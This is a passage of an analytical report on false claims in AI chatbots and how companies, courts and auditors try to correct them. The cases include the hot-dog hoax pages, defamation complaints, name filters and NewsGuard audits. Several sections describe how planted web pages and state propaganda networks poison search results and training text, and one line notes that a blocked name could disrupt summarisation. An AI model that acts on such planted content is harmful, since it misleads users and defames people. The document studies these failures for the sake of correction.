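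A company can't train and release a new model in a day, so the claim must have come through search. Germain's page also had little to compete with, as did the blog about Eldmere. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's figures showed practically no searches for Germain's subject. A false claim about a well-covered subject would have to outrank many accurate pages.

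In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says he chose a silly claim to draw attention to a serious practice. He mentions a study in which about 44 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to "best product" questions cited a company blog that ranked the company's own product first.

When Germain contacted the companies, they told him they already knew about the problem and were working on it. But according to The Donut, the hoax still worked on Google's AI Overviews on 24 February, after the BBC had published his story. The next day, an anonymous reader commented under Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) that Grok had described Germain's hoax article as "deliberately fake". This is weak evidence because nobody can check the conversation, but one would expect such an answer once search could find the BBC story.

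Google's next known step came on 15 May 2026, when it reworded its spam policies to state explicitly that they cover AI responses in search, as PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, Google says this only clarified rules it was already enforcing. If so, the rules were already in force in February and hadn't stopped the hot-dog article.

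Google can withdraw an AI Overview whether or not the web pages behind it change. In January 2026 it withdrew some for liver-related searches after *The Guardian* found inaccurate health information in them, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*.

### What publicity does to a case

Germain had written a second invented ranking, of traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. During his Scientific American interview, the host, Kendra Pierre-Louis, searched for it and got an AI Overview praising two imaginary officers, Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland and Maria "The Spinner" Rodriguez of Miami. Google had by then known about the hot-dog hoax for some time, but whatever it had done about that page evidently didn't cover a very similar one on the same website.

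Attention can also strengthen a false claim. Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* tried to take Germain's title by publishing an article that put her first in a later contest in Paris. The AI tool she asked still named Germain. He thinks the main reason was that other pages had repeated his claim, including his own BBC article, which said it was untrue. Reporters mostly write about hoaxes that succeed, and Notopoulos probably wouldn't have written about her failed one if Germain's hadn't been famous. We therefore can't tell from these cases how often a new false page gets into AI answers.

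The known dates leave large gaps.

| | Bixonimania | Hot-dog ranking | Hula-hoop ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted | Blog post on 16 March 2024; preprints on 26 April and 6 May 2024 | Early February 2026, by Grok's account | Unknown |
| First repeated | April 2024, day unknown | Within 24 hours of posting | Unknown |
| Exposed | 7 April 2026, in *Nature* | By 24 February 2026, by the BBC | By the time of the interview, date unknown |
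| Removed | Trial preprint on 10 April 2026; dates for the other preprint and the blog posts unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Last seen in answers | March 2026 or shortly after, in ChatGPT; later dates unknown | 24 February 2026, in AI Overviews; later dates unknown | During the interview, date unknown |

Even with complete dates, we could not separate the effect of removing a page from the effect of publicity. The retraction, the *Nature* report and the withdrawal of the bixonimania preprint all happened within two weeks. If ChatGPT had stopped mentioning the disease on 11 April, it might have been because the preprint was gone, because search now returned the *Nature* report, or because someone at OpenAI had read the report and intervened.

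An experiment could test whether deleting a false web page is what stops chatbots from repeating its claim. Researchers could post 20 harmless, unrelated made-up claims, wait until chatbots repeated them, then delete ten at random without telling anyone. They would ask the chatbots about all 20 every day to learn how long each one keeps repeating the deleted claims, and whether it also stops repeating those still online. They would have to keep the experiment out of the news until it was over.

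## Complaints and lawsuits over false statements made by models

People who complain about a chatbot usually keep records that the hoax cases lacked, such as a dated letter, the company's reply and screenshots of later answers. These records can show how long the company took to act and whether the false statement came back. But a complaint gives only one side's account, and few of the cases below have reached a finding. The cases are also a skewed sample, because people who get a prompt correction have little reason to sue.

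Eldmere's archivist couldn't bring any of these cases. Defamation law protects reputations, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers data about living people, so neither applies to a town's founding date.

### A birth date that OpenAI said it couldn't correct

On 29 April 2024, noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, filed a complaint against OpenAI with Austria's data protection authority. ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person.

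Schrems had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it*, the company refused, saying it couldn't correct the data. It said it could block answers to certain prompts, such as those containing Schrems's name, but only by blocking everything else about him too.

Researchers had been changing single facts in models' weights since 2022, so OpenAI was wrong if it meant that nobody can do this. Its position is easier to defend for a commercial model whose developer receives many correction requests, because later edits tend to damage earlier ones.

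The case has moved slowly. According to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority attempted conciliation in May 2024 and decided in September that the case was not Austria's alone to handle. Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed the case as pending two years and five months after filing, in about October 2026.

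Under EU rules, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base normally leads on complaints about it, and OpenAI has a subsidiary in Dublin. Cross-Border Data Forum suggests that this rule may have led to other countries' investigations of ChatGPT being absorbed or frozen. In an older complaint from Poland, *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data*, the lawyer Gawronski (2023) represented the researcher Łukasz Olejnik. Mobile World Live reports that Poland's regulator began investigating a complaint that OpenAI had ignored a request to correct false information.

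### A murder that never happened

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crimes and the sentence were false, but the home town and number of sons were correct. Holmen complained to OpenAI and got a standard reply.

In a formal complaint dated 20 March 2025, noyb (2025) asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about Holmen. The public copy blacks out the dates of his question and his request to OpenAI, so outsiders can't tell how quickly the company acted.

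By then OpenAI had released a version of ChatGPT that searched the web when asked about a person. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer, but warns that the incorrect data may still be in the model. The complaint says only that web search might make the false answer less likely.

Neither document includes a test with search switched off. The Decoder tried and failed to get the false story from ChatGPT and four other chatbots. Noyb said the story could be reproduced from other users' accounts but did not publish the evidence. Without a count from before the change, nobody can say how much difference web search made.

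This complaint has also gone to Ireland. noyb's log lists the Irish regulator as the lead authority from June 2025, and Jansen reported in October 2026, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, that the regulator was still handling the case.

### Blocking a name

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer". It stopped partway through its answer and showed an error message. Several other names caused the same error, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. OpenAI restored Mayer's name within days and said one of its tools had flagged it by mistake.

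In 2023, Hood and Turley had both objected publicly to false statements about them from ChatGPT. It had generated a statement that Hood went to prison in a bribery scandal, which he had actually helped to expose. It had also generated a made-up sexual harassment accusation against Turley and a made-up newspaper article to support it. Their complaints are the likely reason for the filters on their names.

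An output filter like this works as soon as the company switches it on, but it blocks every statement that uses the name, true or false. ChatGPT could no longer tell anyone that Hood had been a whistleblower, which was the correction he needed. A teacher with a pupil also called Brian Hood couldn't have asked ChatGPT to write that pupil's school report. Anyone who wanted to stop ChatGPT from summarising a web page could have tried putting a blocked name in the text.

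Blocking a name does not change the model's weights. The blocked names reportedly caused no errors when programmers used OpenAI's models outside the ChatGPT website. A name filter also misses answers that identify the person in another way, such as by job and town.

### Whether blocking counts as correcting

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and requires companies to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. Article 17 lets them have their data erased in certain cases, such as when a company has processed it unlawfully.

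Filtering out ChatGPT's false answers might count as erasing the inaccurate data if it exists only in those answers, but if the model's weights also contain it, the filter only hides it. noyb argues that hiding it is not enough, because the GDPR applies to data a company holds internally just as much as to data it shares.

Regulators disagree about whether a model's weights store personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority published a discussion paper which, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP explains, distinguishes an AI system such as ChatGPT from the language model inside it. The authority argued that the model stores no personal data, so people can exercise their rights over the system's inputs and outputs, but not over the weights. Denmark's regulator had taken a similar position.

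The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a less categorical position in December 2024, deciding that regulators must judge each model separately. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it, deliberately or through ordinary questions, is insignificant.

The relearning tests described earlier support the Board's approach, since they recovered facts that a model had stopped giving. But these were facts the model had learned in training, not statements it had invented. Jansen asks whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data at all, and suggests that this depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. The story about Holmen would presumably appear factual, since it used his full name and real details of his life.

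Even on Hamburg's view, a filter wouldn't give users the right date of birth. OpenAI could supply the date by adding a short, accurate note to the prompt whenever a user asks about Schrems, as the SCR method did with its stored corrections.

### Lawsuits in the United States

The clearest evidence of a failed fix comes from a lawsuit that never reached judgment. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, said he learned in August 2024 that Meta's chatbot was falsely linking him to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He complained to Meta, then sued in Delaware in April 2025. He alleged that Meta had blocked the chatbot from answering questions about him, but that in April its voice feature was still repeating the accusation.

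Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, apologised publicly and acknowledged that the company's fix had not addressed the underlying problem. His admission is stronger evidence than the allegation, because Meta had an incentive to describe the fix as a success. It is also consistent with Meta having filtered one route to the answer and left another open.

Meta and Starbuck settled in August 2025, and Starbuck agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI. The settlement did not disclose what Meta changed. Meta may have extended the filter to the voice feature, given the chatbot a reliable page about him, or retrained the model. Some of these fixes would last much longer than others.

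Starbuck also sued Google, claiming that its Bard chatbot, the predecessor of Gemini, spread false sexual assault allegations and wrongly connected him with a white supremacist (Claims Journal, 2026). On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Bard wrote or whether Google corrected it.

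Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, blames Google's search summaries for lost business. In late 2024, according to PPC Land, its sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts. Some former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued Wolf River. The company sued Google in March 2025, and its complaint alleges that none of the pages Google cited contained the claim. The case later moved to federal court, and no outcome had been reported by late 2026.

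James Keene alleges a longer series of repeated false statements. Keene describes himself as a former FBI operative, and the television series *Black Bird* dramatised his story. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that in May 2025 Google cited Wikipedia for the claim that he was serving a life sentence without parole. The complaint says the Wikipedia article contained no such statement.

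Google knew about the lawsuit by 22 September 2025, when the case moved to federal court. Keene alleges that on 15 June 2026 an AI Overview again described him as serving a life sentence, this time in Butner, North Carolina, and that false claims continued into late September. A judge allowed part of his case to proceed that month, but no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

One American case ended in a judgment in May 2025, when a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. Walters hadn't asked OpenAI for a correction before suing, so the case doesn't show how the company responds to such requests.

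### An order against an AI summary

In a German case, unlike in the American ones, a court examined what happened after the company was notified. On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for disreputable business practices, including luring customers into subscriptions. A second search six days later produced different text with similar accusations.

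According to the judgment of Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), the publisher and its subsidiary sent Google a lawyer's letter on 2 February, and also emailed it. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form, which they then used. They submitted a printout of a search from 10 February that still showed similar accusations. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

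Google later submitted evidence that the Overview had changed, with new texts warning readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. This was a real correction, since it explained the error to people who might have seen it elsewhere. If the correction was in place by the hearing on 23 April, it came between eight and 80 days after the letter.

The cause of the change is less clear. Google attributed it to a revision through machine learning, which could mean a deliberate repair or an ordinary update. The text had already varied between the two January searches, before anyone complained.

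On 28 May, the court issued an injunction forbidding Google to repeat most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google argued that there was no risk of repetition because the old text had disappeared. The court disagreed, noting that the Overviews vary and that the old ones were "at least currently" absent. It wanted a formal promise backed by a penalty, which Google had not given.

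The order is a sensible response to a correction that outsiders can't verify. Google would pay if the claims returned, so the court did not need to know whether the company had changed an index, a prompt or a model. Google can choose how to prevent the claims, and could even stop showing Overviews for the publisher's name.

In deciding what Google should do after a complaint, the court also reasoned that Google can compare an Overview with its source pages without contacting anyone else. It found that Google had not done so even after the publishers complained. This check would have caught the central error, since none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies. It would not catch a false statement that also appears on the source page.

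The ruling is provisional, and Foo's *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reports that Google said it would appeal. Other German courts have refused to issue orders. According to PPC Land, a Frankfurt court rejected a request from plastic surgeons in September 2025 because it considered the disputed Overview correct when read in full, although it accepted that Google could be liable for a false one. A Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims on 1 June 2026. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that the judges saw AI summaries as based on other people's websites, not as the search company's own commercial statements. That reasoning conflicts with the Munich court's, but the Berlin case was not about a damaging falsehood.

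### Invented and absorbed falsehoods

Most of these statements don't seem to have come from a false web page.

| Case | Company knew by | Likely origin of the false statement | Repeated after notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schrems v. OpenAI (complaint) | April 2024 | A guess by the model | Unclear |
| Holmen v. OpenAI (complaint) | March 2025; earlier date withheld | Invented, with some true details | Not once ChatGPT searched the web, by noyb's account |
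| Starbuck v. Meta | August 2024, by his account | Unknown | Alleged; Meta admitted its fix was inadequate |
| Starbuck v. Google | October 2025 | Unknown | Unclear |
| Wolf River v. Google | March 2025 | Invented or misread while summarising pages | Unclear |
| Keene v. Google | September 2025 | Possibly a mix-up with another man | Alleged, until late September 2026 |
| Munich publishers v. Google | 2 February 2026 | A mix-up with other companies | Yes, on the publishers' evidence; corrected later |

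The Munich publishers had no false page to get removed. The first source listed in the Overviews was a law firm's warning about a different business, and it didn't mention the publishers. The court pointed out that they couldn't sue the owners of the source pages for a statement those pages didn't make.

Keene's case may involve a similar mix-up. *Black Bird* tells how he befriended Larry Hall, a convicted kidnapper, in prison. Hall is serving a life sentence at Butner. An accurate article about the series would mention both men, and a model could attach Hall's sentence to Keene's name. Deleting the article would remove true information, so the search company has to fix how the model processes the page, or at least check the answer against the page.

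Unlearning also has no forget set for invented claims about people, because those claims have no source text. Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* reports that noyb searched newspaper archives and other sources for a real case behind Holmen's story and found none. Retraining the entire model, which noyb maintains is the only way to be certain that the false output is gone, could still produce a model that makes up a crime for Holmen, because no training page caused the original false claim.

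A developer could instead train the model to indicate when it has no information about a person. That might be better for Schrems than training it on his real birthday, which would put more of his personal data into the model. He complained partly because ChatGPT guessed a date instead of responding that it had no information.

It is also hard to show that a model invented everything in an answer. The Decoder reports that Holmen had asked about his brother and had other exchanges in the same conversation, and that noyb released only a screenshot of the accusation. Some of the true family details could have come from those earlier messages. noyb says that ChatGPT's memory of previous chats was off, but ChatGPT could still use messages from the current conversation.

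None of these cases clearly involves a false claim that a model learned in training, so they are weak evidence about errors like 1748. They do show that companies can stop a particular answer without finding out what caused it, and that the same accusation can return through another feature or a later search.

A falsehood invented by a model can also become training text. noyb points out that ChatGPT feeds users' conversations back into training by default, though there is no evidence that it did so with Holmen's. News organisations have since repeated the murder story to report that it was false. A future model may learn his name mainly from those articles, which nearly always mention him alongside a crime he didn't commit.

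## Audits repeated over time and across model versions

Someone will have to ask future models the question Holmen asked ChatGPT to find out what they have learned about him. Putting the same questions to successive models is also the most direct way to find out whether a debunked claim becomes less common as developers replace old models. Most of the audits below used new questions each time or tested one group of models only once, so they provide only partial evidence on this.

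### A nonsense phrase that outlived several models

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that resembles the name of a real technique, scanning electron microscopy. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two unrelated errors. When someone digitised two papers from the 1950s, the software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 later used the phrase in English, apparently because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it.

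Publishers took years to react. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, a Russian chemist publicly flagged the phrase in November 2022. Springer Nature retracted that paper in 2024, and MDPI changed the wording in another. Elsevier first defended the phrase as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures" but later issued a correction.

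Snoswell and colleagues gave several models snippets of the original papers and looked at how each continued them. BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) did not produce the phrase. GPT-3 (2020) produced it consistently, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 (both 2024). For one version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most probable continuations all contained the phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative.

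A test like this can roughly date an error. If GPT-2 doesn't produce the phrase and GPT-3 does, the phrase probably entered the training text between the two. Snoswell and colleagues compared what developers had disclosed about each model's training text, and concluded that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl. But GPT-3 was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, and larger models memorize rare phrases better, so GPT-2 might have failed to learn the phrase even if its training text contained it. Testing both models on other rare phrases known to be in both sets of training text would help rule this out.

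The test is weaker evidence of what a model would tell someone who asked. A model continuing a passage is predicting what the passage says, and if the paper contains the phrase, that prediction is correct. Given the first half of the travel blogger's sentence, a model might finish it with 1748 even if it would answer 1784 when asked what year Eldmere was founded. A better test of belief would be to ask the model whether vegetative electron microscopy exists, or to ask it for a method for photographing bacteria and check whether its answer includes the phrase.

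GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 came out before most of the news coverage in early 2025, so they had few debunks to learn from. Snoswell and colleagues suggest that the phrase may now be permanently embedded in AI systems, but the test doesn't show this. A model with a 2026 cutoff could have learned from the debunks as well as the faulty papers, so repeating the test on such a model would be much more informative. The result would also depend on how the developer had filtered the training text. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a filter removing every page with the phrase would also remove their own article debunking it.

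### Retracted papers

A retraction is a more formal correction than a news story, and it has a date. Publishers usually leave a retracted paper online with a notice, a changed title and a watermark (Oppenlaender, 2026, *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*), so a model could learn both the paper and its retraction from the web. It could also learn the paper before it is retracted, since the typical delay before retraction ranges from weeks to years, depending on the publisher.

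In the April 2026 study described earlier, Thelwall tested whether models without web access had learned about retractions. The 161 papers came from a list of the retracted or questioned papers that had received the most online attention. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs. If models learn about any retractions, they should have learned about these.

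| Model | Papers it recognised as retracted | Papers it described as not retracted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) | 88% |

All three models recognised the same 14 papers as retracted, while chance would have produced an overlap of about half a paper, so the few correct answers were not lucky guesses. But even when a model correctly identified a paper as retracted, it usually gave the wrong reason. Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a famous superconductivity paper to fabricated data and results that might not be reproducible. The journal's notice cited the origin of the materials, how the researchers had measured and processed the data, and doubts about the electrical readings.

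For comparison, Thelwall gave the models the full texts of 34,070 sound papers from eight journals. In 48,977 cases the models correctly said that the paper had not been retracted, and in almost as many they gave no usable answer. In 55 cases (40 from GPT OSS and 15 from Gemma 3) they wrongly said that it had been retracted, and some of these answers included a detailed retraction notice that the model had made up.

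Retractions are so rare that a model with a low false-alarm rate can still flag more sound papers than retracted ones. Oppenlaender puts Elsevier's rate at about 4 retractions per 10,000 publications, or 400 per million. If a model recognised 18 per cent of those, it would correctly flag 72. At the false-alarm rate from Thelwall's test with titles and abstracts (28 in about 48,800 answers), it would also flag roughly 570 sound papers. Only about one flag in nine would be right, even assuming the model recognised ordinary retractions as often as famous ones.

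Thelwall's test may understate what the models had learned, because the wording of the question encouraged them to look for the answer in the abstract. Answers that a paper had not been retracted often gave as the reason that the text showed no sign of it. Asking about the scandal by name might have produced more about the retraction. The test also didn't cover whether the paper's findings were true, and a model can miss a retraction but still describe the claim as doubtful.

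A 2025 study by Thelwall and four co-authors suggested that models' answers about a paper might never take its retraction into account. That left open whether the models lacked information about the retraction or had it and left it out of their answers. The 2026 results favour the first explanation for most of these papers, subject to the reservation about the wording of the question.

Searching the web could help a great deal, and Thelwall notes that the online versions of chatbots can check a paper's status. The comparison set provides some slight evidence for this, because it accidentally included three retracted papers whose titles began with "RETRACTED:". Given the full texts, the models detected the retraction in eight cases out of nine. But a search helps only if the copy it finds carries the notice, and the surviving copy of the bixonimania preprint did not. Some publishers also remove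 a paper completely instead of marking it, so a search can find only unmarked copies.

A test of search-enabled tools would need to record which copy of a retracted paper each tool fetched. It should include questions about the paper's findings as well as its retraction status, since most people who rely on a retracted result won't think to ask whether it was retracted.

### What NewsGuard's repeated audits measure

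The rise in false answers that NewsGuard found between August 2024 and August 2025 looks less steady when the audits in between are included. The figures below come from NewsGuard's annual comparison, its June 2025 report and its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

| Date of audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
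| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The chatbots declined to answer 31 per cent of questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of responses that debunked the false claim rose by 14 percentage points, and the share that repeated it rose by 17. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

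The jump from 20 to 35 per cent in one month is too sudden for web search to explain, because most of the chatbots could already search in July. The choice of claims is a likelier cause. NewsGuard picks new ones for every audit, and recent audits have used only ten. If the share of answers repeating a claim varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an average over ten claims has a standard error of 20 ÷ √10, or about 6 points, and the difference between two audits has a standard error of about 9. A gap of 15 points or more would then appear about 9 per cent of the time even if the chatbots hadn't changed. The 20-point figure is a guess, but NewsGuard itself blamed June's poor result on fast-moving news events for which reliable reports were scarce.

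Results for individual chatbots also make it harder to blame web search. Perplexity was built around search from the start, but The Decoder reports that it debunked every false claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of those tested a year later. Something other than the addition of search must have changed, such as the claims, the pages available or the way Perplexity chose among them. Mistral's chatbot repeated 37 per cent of the claims in both years, according to Euronews.

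The 2026 audits show no clear trend. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) put the rate at just over 28 per cent for 11 chatbots, about the same as in June 2025. NewsGuard tested ChatGPT-5.2 in both January and May, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), so comparing the two scores would give some idea of how much a result can change without a new version.

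*Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reported that in July 2026 chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods in 24 per cent of English answers and 33 per cent of Mandarin answers. These figures cover only questions an ordinary user might ask, whereas NewsGuard's usual set also includes prompts that imitate someone trying to produce propaganda. The chatbots listed include ChatGPT-5.5 but also Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, which were both more than a year old, so if the list is right, even a recent audit can include old models.

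The gap between the languages is some of the better evidence that chatbots' answers depend on which pages are available. When asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence for it, but in Mandarin it confirmed the story and cited Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency. The chatbots also gave false answers more often on claims about Taiwan (35 per cent) than on claims about the West (20 per cent). Lin and Blachez suggest that this is because few international outlets cover Taiwan's local news. But the language of a question also affects what a model draws from its weights, and nobody repeated the questions with search switched off to separate the two effects.

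A series of these audits can show whether chatbots are getting better at handling new falsehoods, but not whether old ones fade, because each audit tests new claims. The claims in the June 2025 audit, for example, spread during that month, so no chatbot tested then could have learned them in pretraining. To find out whether a model has lost an old falsehood, NewsGuard would have to keep asking about the claims from 2024.

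### Chatbots, search engines and AI summaries

In their July 2026 test, NPR and NewsGuard also examined whether people would do better with an ordinary search than with a chatbot. For each of 15 false narratives that had appeared since December 2025, the researchers wrote a neutral question and a question that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, and to the search engines Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. NPR did not name the model versions.

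*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that chatbots failed to challenge the falsehood in 12 of 180 answers (7 per cent), while search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages (15 per cent). The 62 AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the ordinary links.

These failure rates use narrow definitions of failure, so a hurried reader might be misled more often than either rate suggests. A chatbot's answer failed only if it opened wrongly, never questioned the story or its source, and reached the wrong conclusion. Chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the narratives, so roughly another 33 answers were muddled, neither failing nor debunking the story. In one, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph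 that it couldn't find official confirmation. A results page failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so a page with one good link among several bad ones passed.

Google's and Bing's AI summaries both draw on web search, as the chatbots do, but in NPR's test Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, while Bing's failed on most of the questions for which they appeared. So a company has a lot of control over whether it produces good or bad answers from the same web. Google disputed NPR's method, arguing that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links.

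The one sign of harm from bad pages was that Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in answers that failed to debunk a narrative than in answers that succeeded. Those sites may have misled it, or they may have been most of what it could find on the harder questions. The comparison can't separate these explanations, since a shortage of good sources would cause both the citations and the errors.

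Judging by the dates, this was probably mainly a test of search. Claude models with a January 2026 cutoff, for instance, could have learned only the earliest narratives in pretraining. The results are therefore encouraging about how models correct retrieved falsehoods, but they provide little evidence about falsehoods learned in training.

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington, told NPR that it helps to ask a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again, because the second answer is usually better. This works against a passing error but would do less for a falsehood that no one had debunked online.

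### The dispute over the Pravda network

Pravda is a Moscow-based network of websites that republishes pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The American Sunlight Project estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of answers, and argued that the network existed to influence chatbots, a practice known as "LLM grooming". By May, NewsGuard was also counting refusals, and its *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports a failure rate of 24 per cent.

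Alyukov and colleagues argued in Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that gaps in reliable coverage explain the problem better. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. They asked each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim, and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site.

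Alyukov and colleagues relied mainly on which questions produced links to Pravda. All 34 links came from narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and none from broad questions about well-covered subjects, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. They reasoned that successful grooming would have affected answers to the broad questions too.

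They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure ones, and for counting answers that repeated a claim while flagging it as disinformation. In an earlier NewsGuard audit of Russian narratives, 152 of 570 answers repeated a false claim outright and 29 did so with a disclaimer, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*. Counting the answers with disclaimers raises the rate from 27 to 32 per cent.

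The two sides use "grooming" in partly different senses. According to Alyukov and colleagues, NewsGuard's report covered false pages planted for search engines to find as well as pages planted for training. In their own test, Alyukov and colleagues treat grooming as an attempt to get content into the training data. But a link to Pravda is a sign that the model searched the web, and a model that had learned a Pravda story in training could repeat it without a link. Counting links therefore can't show whether the network has influenced the model's weights.

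In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers and never cited Pravda. Across all four chatbots, only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The other false answers may have come from other websites, the models' weights or guessing. Alyukov and colleagues think the chatbots are unlikely to have made these answers up, because several supported the same false claims. However, they had asked for a "yes" or "no", and chatbots inclined to say yes will often agree with one another.

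A gap in coverage and a deliberate campaign can also work together. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, cites research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting such gaps. Riddle, a website about Russian affairs, argues for the same reason that the Harvard findings don't contradict NewsGuard's. Alyukov and colleagues replied that Pravda translates whatever pro-Kremlin outlets publish, whether or not Western media cover the subject, while a campaign aimed at gaps would concentrate on obscure stories. That is a fair point about the network's intentions, but it matters less for correction, because a page can fill a gap even if nobody meant it to.

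If models repeat false claims because no reliable page addresses them, publishing one should help, and some evidence suggests that it does. Abu-Fadel reports that in research by Morgan Wack and others, models rejected 93 per cent of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76 per cent of the others. Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent claims, which also get more news coverage, so their articles may not account for the whole difference. In November 2025, a writer at UTS (2025), an Australian university, put two of NewsGuard's Pravda questions to ChatGPT and Copilot, which called both claims false and linked to fact-checkers.

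Gaps can also differ between chatbots. In a June 2026 audit of six models, Stanford HAI found that Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 per cent of its answers about the news, GPT-5 in 0.2 per cent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The BBC blocks AI companies' crawlers and has threatened to sue companies that ignore the block. If a company complies, its chatbot effectively has no access to a debunk published only by the BBC.

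### Whether propaganda reaches the training text

The best evidence that state media reaches training data concerns China. Lin and Blachez describe a study of a widely used open training dataset, published in *Nature* in May 2026. Almost a quarter of the dataset's content about Chinese political leaders and institutions overlapped substantially with phrases from state-coordinated media. This shows that the material was in the dataset, but not that the overlapping text was false or how much any model learned from it.

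Researchers have only recently had the means to check this for most other countries. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, published in October 2026, presents a collection of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages and examines how much of this material is in web data for language models. According to the paper, no open study had previously linked web crawls to state control of individual outlets on this scale. The paper separately examines whether retrieving such articles changes a model's answers.

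*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered its training text for propaganda by removing Russian-language text on certain topics. They reasoned that Russian law suppresses opposing views on these topics, so ordinary Russian web pages also tend to repeat the official line. Blocking a list of propaganda sites would miss those pages. As far as the developers knew, nobody had filtered training text this way before. Training a second copy of the model without the filter would show how much difference it makes.

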